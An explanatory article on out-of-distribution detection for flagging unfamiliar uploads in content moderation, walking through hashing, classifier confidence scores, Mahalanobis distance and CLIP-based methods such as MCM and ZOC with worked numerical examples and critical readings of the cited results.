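# Out-of-distribution detection for content moderation: flagging unfamiliar uploads, and how well it holds when uploaders adapt

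## Moderation review and what counts as novel content

Content moderation means checking what users post against a platform's rules and acting on violations. Platforms automate much of this with software that recognises copies of material their moderators have already judged and software that sorts new material into categories learned from examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a branch of machine learning that tries to flag what falls outside such categories. Researchers proposed it for settings where a confident wrong answer does damage. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a diagnostic system that encounters an unknown disease and a self-driving car that encounters an unknown situation and should hand control to a human. The equivalent in moderation is an unfamiliar upload that goes to a human reviewer. Most of the measurements come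 from benchmarks of ordinary objects and scenes, not from platforms, so their figures are at best a rough guide to performance on a platform.

### One upload through the pipeline

An imaginary marketplace for second-hand goods forbids alcohol and nicotine products. Someone uploads a photograph of a tin of nicotine pouches, which nobody has offered there before.

The marketplace first checks whether the image is a copy of something its moderators have removed. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, calls this matching and contrasts it with prediction, which means trying to identify what kind of thing a new item is. Matching relies on hashes, short fingerprints that software computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Perceptual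 hashes are similar for images that look alike, so they also find resized copies and copies saved in another format.

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains average hashing, one of the simplest methods. The software converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 8 by 8 pixels, and writes a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest, giving a string of 64 digits. To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ and reports a match if the count is small enough.

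A fingerprint of this kind records the layout of an image, not what it depicts. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Matching also needs an entry in a database, so somebody must already have found, judged and hashed an earlier copy. In 2022, Ofcom knew of shared databases for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and intimate images posted without consent, but of none for fraudulent advertisements or images that promote illegal drugs. The tin of pouches produces no match, but neither does a holiday snapshot, so the lack of a match doesn't show whether the tin is allowed.

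Classifiers come next. To build one, according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), platforms usually have a policy team write guidelines and human annotators label examples according to them, then train a model to reproduce the labels. For *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) interviewed platforms and software vendors on Ofcom's behalf. They report that most of the platforms run each item through many systems that tag it, and that separate rules then use the tags to decide whether to block the item or send it to a person.

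Suppose the marketplace's classifier has learned six categories: furniture, clothing, bicycles, cosmetics, alcohol and cigarettes. A standard classifier turns its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one across the categories it has learned, so it can't assign any probability to "something else". A round tin looks rather like a pot of face cream, so the classifier may well label a photograph of one as cosmetics with 90% probability, and the photograph then goes online.

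Deployed systems have similar gaps. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which tested three of them on AI-generated pictures, reports that Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation system had no specific category for hate speech or for stereotypes. The testers had to treat the highest score in any category as a sign that the system had detected something.

Once the photograph is online, the marketplace depends on its users to report it. A user has to see the item, recognise a problem and decide to report it, and a buyer who wants nicotine pouches will not report a listing for them. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), which deals with hash matching for intimate images, lists user reports, complaints and sampling as ways to find what the automated check has missed.

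Platforms can miss a good deal of unsafe content even when it resembles material they have already moderated. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined posts on the social network Bluesky that were similar in meaning to posts the platform had moderated. Human annotators judged nearly 35% of them to be unsafe posts that the platform had missed. Because the sample consisted of similar posts, the figure can't be used to estimate the share of all posts that are unsafe and missed, and it is little evidence about content that is truly new.

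Human review is the last step, and the only one where a person can read the label on the product's tin. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation research, cites models' worse performance on examples unlike their training data as a reason to keep people involved. But reviewers see only what an earlier step sends them, and they apply written rules. Platforms told Winder and colleagues that it is hard to write a policy that defines a particular harm precisely. If the marketplace's rules said "tobacco" instead of "nicotine", a reviewer would have no clear ground for removing a product that contains no tobacco.

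Once a reviewer has decided, software can find duplicates and apply the same verdict to them, and the labelled image can be added to the data for the next round of training. OOD detection would send the tin to a reviewer before anyone had complained, because it does not closely resemble any of the six categories.

### New to the database, the classifier or the rulebook

"Novel" can mean three things here: the upload matches nothing in a hash database, it falls outside a classifier's categories, or it does a kind of harm that no policy yet covers. An upload can easily be novel in one sense but not another, as four uploads to the marketplace show.

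| Upload | Copy in the hash database? | Category in the classifier? | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new photograph of a cigarette packet | No | Yes | Forbidden |
| A repost of a pouch advertisement that a moderator removed last week | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| The first photograph of a potted cactus | No | No | Harmless |
| A photograph of a locked bicycle, posted to tell thieves where it stands | No | Yes | Harmful, but no rule mentions it |

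Nearly all uploads are new to the database, so the absence of a match is useless as a warning. Regulators nevertheless tend to mean content missing from the database when they refer to novel content. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), for example, recommends technology that can detect child sexual abuse images nobody has previously identified. Those images belong to a long-established category, which a classifier can in principle learn.

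OOD detection should flag content that is new to the classifier, whether or not it is new to the world. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) had a language model write its own labels for illicit promotional texts and then merge more than 2,900 of them into broader groups. This produced eight categories that earlier studies had not listed, including usury, illegal immigration and software piracy, even though these are old offences.

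The same work suggests that a missing category does not always hurt performance much. When Wu and colleagues left one category at a time out of the examples they showed the model, performance fell by less than 6% compared with the full set for more than half of the 12 categories, apparently because advertisements for different illegal goods have a lot in common. But the experiment covered only text, and the language models had probably already been trained on material about all 12 subjects. An image classifier with six fixed outputs has much less prior information to help it with a missing category.

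The locked bicycle is a harder case because its photograph is ordinary and the harm lies in the purpose of the post. Shenkman and colleagues give the example of pictures of baked goods, which are innocent in most settings but advertise drugs in others. Software that scores only the image cannot tell the two uses apart. The rules also change. *Case as Judge* (2026) observes that the same content may be judged differently on different platforms, in different cultures and after a policy update, and that a policy change can force a platform to rewrite rules and retrain its models. OOD detection can help with an uncovered kind of harm only when that harm also looks unfamiliar.

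By contrast, the cactus upload is new to the classifier but harmless. Any detector that flags the pouches for being unfamiliar could flag the cactus for the same reason. A flag should therefore lead to human review, because automatically removing flagged uploads would also remove harmless ones like the cactus.

Finally, some misses do not involve novel content. A classifier that labels an ordinary cigarette packet as cosmetics, for example, has misclassified an item from a category it was built to handle. Lu and colleagues treat detecting such mistakes as a separate problem, and some of the unsafe posts that Bluesky missed may be mistakes of this kind.

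### Familiar and unfamiliar content

In-distribution (ID) content is any kind of content that a system has learned from examples or that its operators have specified as expected. All other content is out-of-distribution. Whether content is ID doesn't depend on whether it is allowed. For the marketplace, sofas and cigarettes are both ID, although it permits sofas and forbids cigarettes.

Content can be unfamiliar in two ways. A semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, such as pouches when the system has learned to recognize cigarettes. A style shift, which papers usually call covariate shift, is a change in how the image looks but not in what it shows, such as a pencil drawing of a cigarette packet or a photograph of one in bad light. AI-generated images may be an important example of style shift. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* found that the moderation systems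 it tested performed poorly on these images, and suggests that part of the reason is likely that developers had trained the systems mainly on real-world pictures.

Whether a detector should flag a change in style depends on whether the classifier still recognises the content. Flagging a drawing of a cigarette packet wastes a reviewer's time if the classifier already recognises the packet, but if it doesn't, the flag may be the only thing that brings the drawing to anyone's attention.

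Unfamiliar content also varies in how much it differs from what a system has learned. An electric scooter is near-OOD for a system that has learned bicycles, and a weather map is far-OOD for one that has learned only things people sell. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) built a test around this difference in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They took a classifier trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and sorted the categories of ImageNet, a large general image collection, into ID, near-OOD and far-OOD by how close in meaning they were to those scenes.

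The sorting exposed a weakness in the common practice of treating one dataset as familiar and another as unfamiliar. The scene classifier labelled an ImageNet picture of a mountain tent as "campsite". The usual test would count that picture as OOD because it came from ImageNet, though most users would accept the label. The choice of benchmark also changed which detection methods performed best. Recalcati and colleagues examined 63 research articles from 2015 to 2021 and found that 87% used CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution pictures in ten categories. A platform should expect harder cases, since a new variant of a forbidden product will often look like an old one or like something the rules allow.

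### From a score to a flag

An OOD detector gives each image a novelty score, which is higher when the content looks less familiar. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags images that score above it and accepts the rest as familiar. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more familiar ones, so a detector has to be judged on both the unfamiliar images it misses and the familiar ones it flags. Here are ten images with invented scores.

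| Image | Kind | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa | ID | 0.10 |
| Winter coat | ID | 0.15 |
| Wine bottle | ID | 0.20 |
| Tin of nicotine pouches | OOD | 0.25 |
| Bicycle | ID | 0.30 |
| Electric scooter | OOD | 0.50 |
| Cigarette packet in bad light | ID | 0.55 |
| Potted cactus | OOD | 0.60 |
| Handwritten letter | OOD | 0.70 |
| Weather map | OOD | 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD item gets a higher score than a random ID item. Five OOD and five ID images make 25 pairs. The image of the pouches scores higher than three of the ID images, the scooter higher than four, and the cactus, the letter and the map higher than all five. So the OOD image scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%. Guessing would give 50%. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but a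 platform has to choose one to decide which uploads to flag.

FPR95 is the share of OOD items the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID items. With only five ID images, the system must accept all five to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.55. The pouches and the scooter score below that, but the other two of the five OOD images pass as familiar, so FPR95 is 40%.

The name FPR95 can seriously mislead moderators. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and to moderators a false positive is normally a flagged post that breaks no rule. In OOD detection papers that report FPR95, "familiar" is the positive answer, so a false positive is an unfamiliar item that the detector missed. An FPR95 of 40% means that the detector missed 40% of the OOD items.

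It is easier to think in terms of the detection rate at 5% false flags, which is 100% minus FPR95: the share of OOD items that the system flags when it also flags 5% of familiar ones. In the example it is 60%. (With so few images no familiar one is actually flagged. In a test with 1,000 ID images, about 50 would be.)

One odd-looking familiar image can lower the detection rate much more than AUROC. Suppose the badly lit cigarette packet had scored 0.95. AUROC would drop only from 88% to 76%. But the threshold would have to rise to 0.95 to accept all five ID images, which is above the score of every OOD image, so the detection rate would fall from 60% to zero. The small sample exaggerates the effect, but even in a large test the threshold depends on the oddest-looking familiar images, and a platform's familiar uploads include many odd ones.

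### Comparing images with words

A novelty score can come from a classifier's outputs or from comparing an image with written descriptions. Much of the later work makes this comparison with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two parts, one that converts an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that converts text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both on about 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption would receive vectors pointing in similar directions. Software can therefore measure how well any image fits any phrase by comparing their vectors.

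The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP's vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If an image has the vector (3, 4) and the phrase "a photo of a bicycle" has (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If "a photo of a sofa" has (4, −3), it is (12 − 12) / 25, or 0. The image fits the first phrase far better, and this comparison doesn't require training a classifier on bicycles.

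## Novelty scores from classifiers and from words, 2017 to 2022

The novelty score that takes the least work to add comes from a classifier the platform already runs. If the classifier's raw outputs or probabilities tend to differ between familiar and unfamiliar photographs, software can compute a score from them without new training. From 2021, researchers also used CLIP to compare images with the names of the expected categories, so that a platform would not need its own classifier. They tested all these scores on public image collections, not on platform uploads.

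### Confidence as a sign of familiarity

In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a baseline: take the highest probability that the classifier gives to any category, and treat the image as unfamiliar if that probability is low. The probabilities come from a function called softmax, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, write as

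S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x) / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x) / T)

Here f_i(x) is the classifier's raw output for category i on image x. The denominator adds up the numerators for all categories. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest S_i when T is 1.

If a classifier with three categories gives an image the raw outputs 5, 1 and 0, the maximum softmax probability is 97.6%. For a second image with outputs 2, 1.5 and 1, it is 50.6%, so the second image looks less familiar. High values mean familiar content, as they do for ODIN, the "in" and "out" word score and MCM below. Negating any of these scores gives a novelty score, where high values mean unfamiliar content.

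The method relies on a classifier spreading its probability over several categories when an image belongs to none of them, which classifiers often fail to do. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. On images of random noise, the baseline had an FPR95 of 95.4%. It therefore detected only 4.6% of the noise images while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones, about what random flagging would achieve, even though its AUROC was 81.8%.

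ODIN, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed, leaves the classifier as it is but changes how the software computes the score. It raises the temperature, to 1,000 in their best-known test. With N categories and a temperature that high, the top probability is very nearly

(1/N) × (1 + (f_max − f_mean) / T)

where f_max is the highest raw output and f_mean is the average of all of them. Every probability ends up close to 1/N, but the tiny differences that remain rank images by how far the top output rises above the average. At a temperature of 1, many images crowd together near 100%, and the score depends mainly on the category that comes second.

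ODIN also alters the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T))

The subscript ŷ stands for the category with the highest probability. The gradient, ∇ₓ, gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise that probability. The software moves every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, in that direction and reruns the classifier on the altered image. This helps if the alteration raises the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, as Liang and colleagues observed.

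In the main ODIN experiment, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones were small patches cut from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. ODIN cut a DenseNet's false positive rate (FPR95) from 34.7% to 4.3%, which means the detection rate at 5% false flags rose from 65.3% to 95.7%.

Other combinations improved less. With a Wide ResNet, another type of classifier, the false positive rate on the same images fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on whole Tiny-ImageNet pictures shrunk to size, it fell from 82.2% to 44.3%, so the detector still missed more than two in five unfamiliar images. Liang and colleagues found that detection tended to get worse as the unfamiliar pictures became statistically more similar to the familiar ones.

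The tuning may have inflated these results. For each collection of unfamiliar images, the researchers set aside 1,000 and chose the temperature and ε that worked best on them. A platform has no such sample of content it hasn't yet received. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appeared to be unimportant. This is somewhat reassuring, but a public benchmark is much less varied than the uploads to a marketplace.

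### Energy and distance

Softmax discards some information, because adding the same number to every raw output leaves the probabilities unchanged. A classifier that outputs 10, 6 and 5 for one image and 5, 1 and 0 for another gives both a maximum softmax probability of 97.6%. The energy score retains the difference:

E(x; T) = −T · log Σ_j exp(f_j(x) / T)

At a temperature of 1, the energy is −10.02 for the first image and −5.02 for the second. Higher energy means less familiar content, so the second image gets the higher novelty score. The score is reliable only if familiar images produce larger raw outputs overall, regardless of which category has the largest output.

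Using this information can substantially reduce false positives. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of a CLIP model, with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k as the familiar content. With this classifier, the false positive rate averaged 59.9% for maximum softmax probability and 35.9% for energy across four collections of unfamiliar images.

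The Mahalanobis distance takes its information from an earlier stage. Just before a classifier produces its raw outputs, it represents the image as a list of numbers, usually called features. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, a paper mainly about attacks on such scores, sets out the method. The software averages the features of the training images in each category k to get a centre, μ_k. It also computes a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies within the categories and which features vary together. For a new image with features z, the distance to category k is

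MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

and the novelty score is the smallest of these distances.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to features that vary a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, and a category's centre is at (0, 0). An image at (10, 0) has a distance of 10²/100, or 1. An image at (0, 3) is nearer in the ordinary sense, but its distance is 3²/1, or 9, because it differs from the centre in a feature that varies little among familiar images. The method assumes that each category forms a bell-shaped cloud around its centre and that all the clouds have the same shape.

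Relative Mahalanobis distance adds one more cloud, which the software fits to all the training images together without regard to category. It subtracts the distance to that cloud:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)

The smallest result is again the novelty score. An odd camera angle, for example, might put a photograph of a sofa far from the centre of every category, including furniture. If it also puts the photograph far from the overall centre, the subtraction cancels part of the effect. This assumes that whatever makes an image unusual for the whole collection is little evidence of whether it belongs to one of the categories.

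Fort compared these scores on a large vision transformer, a more recent type of classifier, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar content and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar. This is a near-OOD test, since both collections contain small pictures of animals, vehicles and similar things. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 94.28%, relative Mahalanobis distance 97.11% and plain Mahalanobis distance 97.98%. Fort puts human performance at about 96%. He describes the relative version as generally better for near-OOD content, but here the plain distance scored slightly higher.

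The transformer in this test had been trained further on CIFAR-100. Ming and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from CLIP's image features without further training, and it reached only 73.14% with ImageNet-1k as the familiar content. The two tests differ in several ways, so the gap can't all be due to training.

### How the classifier's training changes the score

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, isolated the effect of training by comparing 56 classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained on ImageNet by different methods. They applied 21 detection methods to each classifier and tested them on eight collections of unfamiliar images.

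Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar images, as earlier work had suggested, but only up to about 76% accuracy, the level of the standard ResNet-50. Beyond that, AUROC tended to decline slightly. The decline was weak on average (a rank correlation of −0.08, against 0.38 below 76%), but it varied a lot between methods. They link it to training techniques such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine training images. These techniques made the highest raw outputs more alike from image to image, so familiar and unfamiliar content overlapped more.

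The researchers also measured what caused the variation in AUROC. How much the unfamiliar images differed from ImageNet accounted for 34% of it. The pairing of classifier and detection method accounted for another 21%, more than the classifier or the method did separately, so the best method for one classifier may do poorly on another. Apart from a preliminary check on vision transformers, the study covered only ResNet-50, and none of the classifiers was built for moderation, but the finding probably applies there too. A platform that retrains its classifier should test its novelty detector again, even if the new classifier is more accurate. For classifiers with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods that use distances or feature statistics, such as relative Mahalanobis distance, because these were usually more stable.

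They also found that maximum softmax probability separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 67.7%. On a platform, many of the images it flags could therefore show ordinary products that the classifier had misclassified. Reviewers may want to see some of these, but checking them takes time meant for new kinds of content.

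### Replacing the classifier with two lists of words

Every score so far depends on a classifier trained on labelled examples of the expected categories. CLIP can use the names of the categories instead of examples, which changes what counts as unfamiliar. CLIP's training images probably included plenty of cactuses, so a photograph of a cactus is hardly new to the model. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, therefore defines OOD content for CLIP as anything outside the categories the user has named, regardless of what CLIP has learned. The cactus is OOD if the marketplace's list doesn't mention plants.

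CLIP alone will not flag it. When software uses CLIP as a classifier, it picks the label with the highest similarity to the image, and some label always has the highest similarity. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan gave the model something else to choose. They supplied "in" words for the expected content and "out" words for the unexpected content. As Fort later set out the score, it is

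score(x) = max_i CLIP(x, in-word_i) − max_j CLIP(x, out-word_j)

where CLIP(x, w) is the similarity between image x and word w. Take a photograph of an electric scooter. If its best match among the "in" words is "bicycle", at 0.24, and its best match among the "out" words is "scooter", at 0.29, the score is −0.05. The negative sign means that an "out" word fits better. The method assumes that the user can name the unexpected content, or at least something close to it.

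Fort reports an AUROC of 94.68% for CLIP with the category names of CIFAR-100 as "in" words and those of CIFAR-10 as "out" words. That is slightly above the 94.28% that maximum softmax probability achieved with the large vision transformer, although CLIP had received no training on either collection for the task. But the comparison favors the word-based method, because the detector had an exact list of the categories it was supposed to find unfamiliar. A marketplace could not include a product such as nicotine pouches on such a list before knowing about it.

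Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan also tried a list of "out" words that requires no such knowledge, made by putting "the opposite of" in front of each expected category name. AUROC was 61.37% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar content and 71.89% with the roles reversed. Both scores are better than guessing, but the researchers found no significant advantage over using the expected names alone. An "out" word evidently has to describe something one could photograph, which "the opposite of a bicycle" doesn't.

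### Candidate labels from the image itself

In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) thought it impractical to expect labels for unseen content in advance. Their method, ZOC, generates possible labels separately for each image.

The researchers attached a text generator to CLIP's image encoder and trained it on MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. When a new image arrives, the generator writes a description word by word. At each position, ZOC keeps the 35 most likely words instead of only the best one, because a varied set of words is more useful here than a good sentence. These words become candidate labels. The software puts each candidate label and each expected label into the phrase "This is a photo of a …", measures the similarity of every phrase to the image, and applies softmax to the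 whole set. The novelty score is the share of probability that does not go to the expected labels:

S(x) = 1 − Σ_{y expected} P(y | x)

If the expected labels receive 20% of the probability between them, the score is 0.8.

The score can be high even when the generator misses the right word. In one example, the expected labels were airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the image showed a boat. "Boat" was not among the candidates, but other candidates fitted the image better than the six expected labels did, so the score was high.

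Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on five benchmarks. For most of these, they split one collection into familiar and unfamiliar categories, such as six CIFAR-10 categories against the other four. ZOC's average AUROC was 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for maximum softmax probability on CLIP with only the expected labels. A method that trained a classifier starting from CLIP's weights averaged 89.9%, tied with ZOC on Tiny-ImageNet and did better on CIFAR-100, with 83.5% against 82.1%, so their claim that ZOC beat all the baselines by a large margin is too strong. ZOC's advantage over that method is that it needs no labelled examples of the expected categories.

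The errors the researchers show would matter to a marketplace. In one, "espresso" was an expected label, but the generator produced "coffee" for a photograph of an espresso. Probability went to "coffee", which made a familiar image look unfamiliar. The opposite error also occurred. Images of tractors received low novelty scores because they resembled the expected labels "school bus" and "go-kart", and a picture of guacamole passed as familiar because "frying pan" was on the list. A tin of pouches could similarly pass as "cosmetics".

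### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming and colleagues did without "out" words altogether. Their method, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), needs only CLIP and the list of expected labels. The software puts each label into the phrase "this is a photo of a …" and measures the cosine similarity, s_i, between the image and each phrase. The score is the largest softmax probability:

MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

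The symbol τ is the temperature again, and a high score means familiar content.

In an invented example, the expected labels are "bicycle", "sofa" and "wine bottle", and image A has similarities of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.19 to them. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 1.323, 1.221 and 1.209, which add up to 3.754, so the score is 1.323 / 3.754, or 35.2%. Image B is less similar to all three labels, with similarities of 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. Its exponentials are 1.162, 1.073 and 1.062, which add up to 3.296, so its score is 1.162 / 3.296, which is also 35.2%.

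The scores are exactly equal. Each of B's similarities is 0.13 lower than A's, and subtracting 0.13 from a similarity multiplies its exponential by exp(−0.13), or 0.878. This factor appears in both the top and the bottom of the formula and cancels, so only the differences between the labels' similarities affect the score. B fits "bicycle" badly, but it fits "sofa" and "wine bottle" worse by the same margins as A does, so MCM rates the two images as equally familiar. MCM measures how clearly one label fits better than the others, not whether any label fits well.

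Changing the temperature can't separate A from B, but it can change how both compare with other images. Image C, which might show a bicycle leaning against a sofa, has similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.05.

| Temperature | Score of A and of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.95% | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 33.6% |

At low temperatures, the order of A and C depends on the label in second place. C has a strong second label, so it looks less familiar than A. At a temperature of 1 or more, the similarities differ so little that the approximation for ODIN's high temperature applies here too, and the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the best similarity and the average. That gap is 0.083 for C and 0.057 for A, so C looks more familiar. This order is better for a marketplace that sells both bicycles and sofas.

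### Why softmax helps although it discards the overall fit

In a test by Ming and colleagues, softmax worked better than the highest similarity alone, even though it hides the difference between A and B. They used 100 ImageNet categories as familiar content and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as unfamiliar content. Softmax at a temperature of 1 reduced the false positive rate by 22.6 percentage points compared with the highest similarity alone. A temperature of 10 gave a similar result, as expected from the table.

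They attribute this to overlap between the highest similarities of familiar and unfamiliar images, especially when the list of labels is long. An unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to every label, whereas a familiar one is clearly more similar to its best label than to the average label. They prove that, under a formal version of this assumption, softmax with a high enough temperature produces fewer false positives than the highest similarity alone.

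For their example with 100 categories, they estimate that a temperature above 0.65 is "high enough", so the temperature of 1 that they used qualifies. This estimate is fragile because it depends on a threshold that they give as about 0.011, and values that round to 0.011 put the minimum temperature anywhere from roughly 0.46 to 1.25. It also assumes that an unfamiliar image has a similarity of about 0.23 to its second-best label. If that similarity is much lower, as it is for image B, the minimum rises and the proof may not cover a temperature of 1. The measured improvement is better evidence for softmax than the proof is.

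Whether softmax helps depends on what the list covers. The following detection rates, at 5% false flags, come from the smaller of the two main CLIP models that Ming and colleagues used. Each is an average over four collections of unfamiliar images: one of wildlife, two of scenes and one of textures.

| Expected content | MCM | Highest similarity without softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 99.9% | 99.9% |
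| Pet breeds | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Dishes | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| 10 ImageNet categories | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| 20 ImageNet categories | 97.4% | 86.1% |
| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 57.3% | 30.9% |

When all the labels name the same kind of thing, such as cars, detection is easy with or without softmax, presumably because a landscape doesn't look much like any car. The 1,000 ImageNet categories include animals, tools, vehicles and food, and many unfamiliar images resemble one of them. With these labels, MCM misses more than 40% of the unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. A general marketplace also has a broad range of expected content, so the bottom row is probably a better guide for it than the top one.

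### MCM against methods that use images

Ming and colleagues emphasise their result on a near-OOD test, in which the familiar content was ten ImageNet categories and the unfamiliar content was 20 others with similar meanings, such as wolves where the familiar list had dogs. MCM reached an AUROC of 98.71%. The Mahalanobis distance, which the researchers computed from CLIP's image features without any text, reached 85.60%, so using words added 13.1 percentage points. The false positive rate was 5.0% for MCM and 78.3% for the Mahalanobis distance.

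The comparison supports using words over only one way of using visual features, and other results from the same experiment are less favourable to words. A classifier trained on CLIP's image features, with maximum softmax probability as its score, reached 98.31%, almost the same as MCM. When the researchers swapped the familiar and unfamiliar categories, the classifier had a slightly lower false positive rate than MCM (12.5% against 12.9%).

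They also tested unfamiliar objects against familiar backgrounds, such as a boat on water where the familiar images show birds on water. The Mahalanobis distance did better than MCM, with an AUROC of 99.55% against 98.36%, while the trained classifier fell to 90.99%. A marketplace would often meet a similar case, such as a new product on the same kitchen table as the old ones. The classifier had probably learned to rely on the backgrounds in its training images, and MCM never used those images.

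With ImageNet-1k as the familiar content, MCM outperformed several methods that require training, including maximum softmax probability on a trained classifier. Ming and colleagues state that it outperforms methods that require training, but the energy score did better with the same CLIP model. Its AUROC was 93.50% against MCM's 91.49% with the larger version of the model, and 92.26% against 90.77% with the smaller one. A platform with enough labelled examples of its expected categories could still do better by training a classifier.

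MCM also did better than ZOC when the researchers used 20 ImageNet categories as the familiar content, although they ran their own version of ZOC with a stronger text generator and a filter. They note that ZOC needs a reliable description of every image, which requires more computation, and that its candidate labels may overlap in meaning with the expected ones. This happened when ZOC matched the espresso with "coffee".

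### Rewriting the expected categories

The main attraction for a platform is that staff can change the list in plain words. If the marketplace decides to admit houseplants, someone adds "potted plant" to the expected labels and the software computes one new text vector. CLIP stays the same, and nobody has to collect or label photographs of plants to train a classifier. One copy of CLIP could also serve several marketplaces with different lists.

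A new list of labels requires a new threshold. Each additional label adds a term to the softmax denominator, which shifts all the scores, so the old threshold no longer accepts 95% of familiar images. To set a new one, the marketplace needs a sample of familiar uploads, though far fewer than it would need to train a classifier. Very short lists are also a problem. With a single expected label, the numerator and denominator are identical, so every image scores 100%.

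The wording around the labels also affects the false positive rate. Ming and colleagues averaged the text vectors of five phrases, such as "a blurry photo of a …" and "a photo of many …", instead of using just one. With ImageNet-1k and the larger CLIP model, this lowered the rate from 38.2% to 35.2%. A set of 80 phrases did slightly worse than the five. The software can compute the averages in advance, so the extra phrases don't slow down processing uploads.

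However the labels are phrased, MCM measures how well an image fits its best label relative to the others. If the tin of pouches fits "cosmetics" poorly but fits furniture, clothing, bicycles, alcohol and cigarettes even less, it can score as high as a real pot of face cream and pass as familiar. Later methods address this by adding negative labels, which are words for content outside the expected categories.

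## Checking an image against its own caption, 2022 to 2024

Most uploads come with text, such as the title and description a seller writes on the marketplace. MCM and ZOC don't use this text and instead compare the image with the operator's labels or with software-generated words. Other detectors measure whether an image and its text belong together, so they can catch things that a list of expected labels misses, such as a photograph of a bicycle under a description of a sofa. Their weakness in moderation is that the uploader usually writes the text.

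### The likelihood of a generated caption

One related design doesn't use the uploader's text at all. A captioning model describes an image one word at a time and gives each word a probability, which depends on the image and the words so far. Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2022), in *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning*, used the probability of the finished caption as a measure of familiarity:

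log P(caption | image) = Σ_z log P(w_z | image, w_1, …, w_{z−1})

Here w_z is the caption's z-th word, and a high value means familiar content.

Suppose the model writes "a bicycle" for a photograph of a bicycle, with a probability of 0.9 for "a" and 0.8 for "bicycle". The whole caption has a probability of 0.72, and its natural logarithm is −0.33. If a photograph of an electric scooter gets the same caption, but "bicycle" has a probability of only 0.3, the logarithm falls to −1.31. Shalev and colleagues found that their models gave nouns, verbs and adjectives lower probabilities on unfamiliar images, while words such as "a" and "in" had the same average probability on familiar and unfamiliar images.

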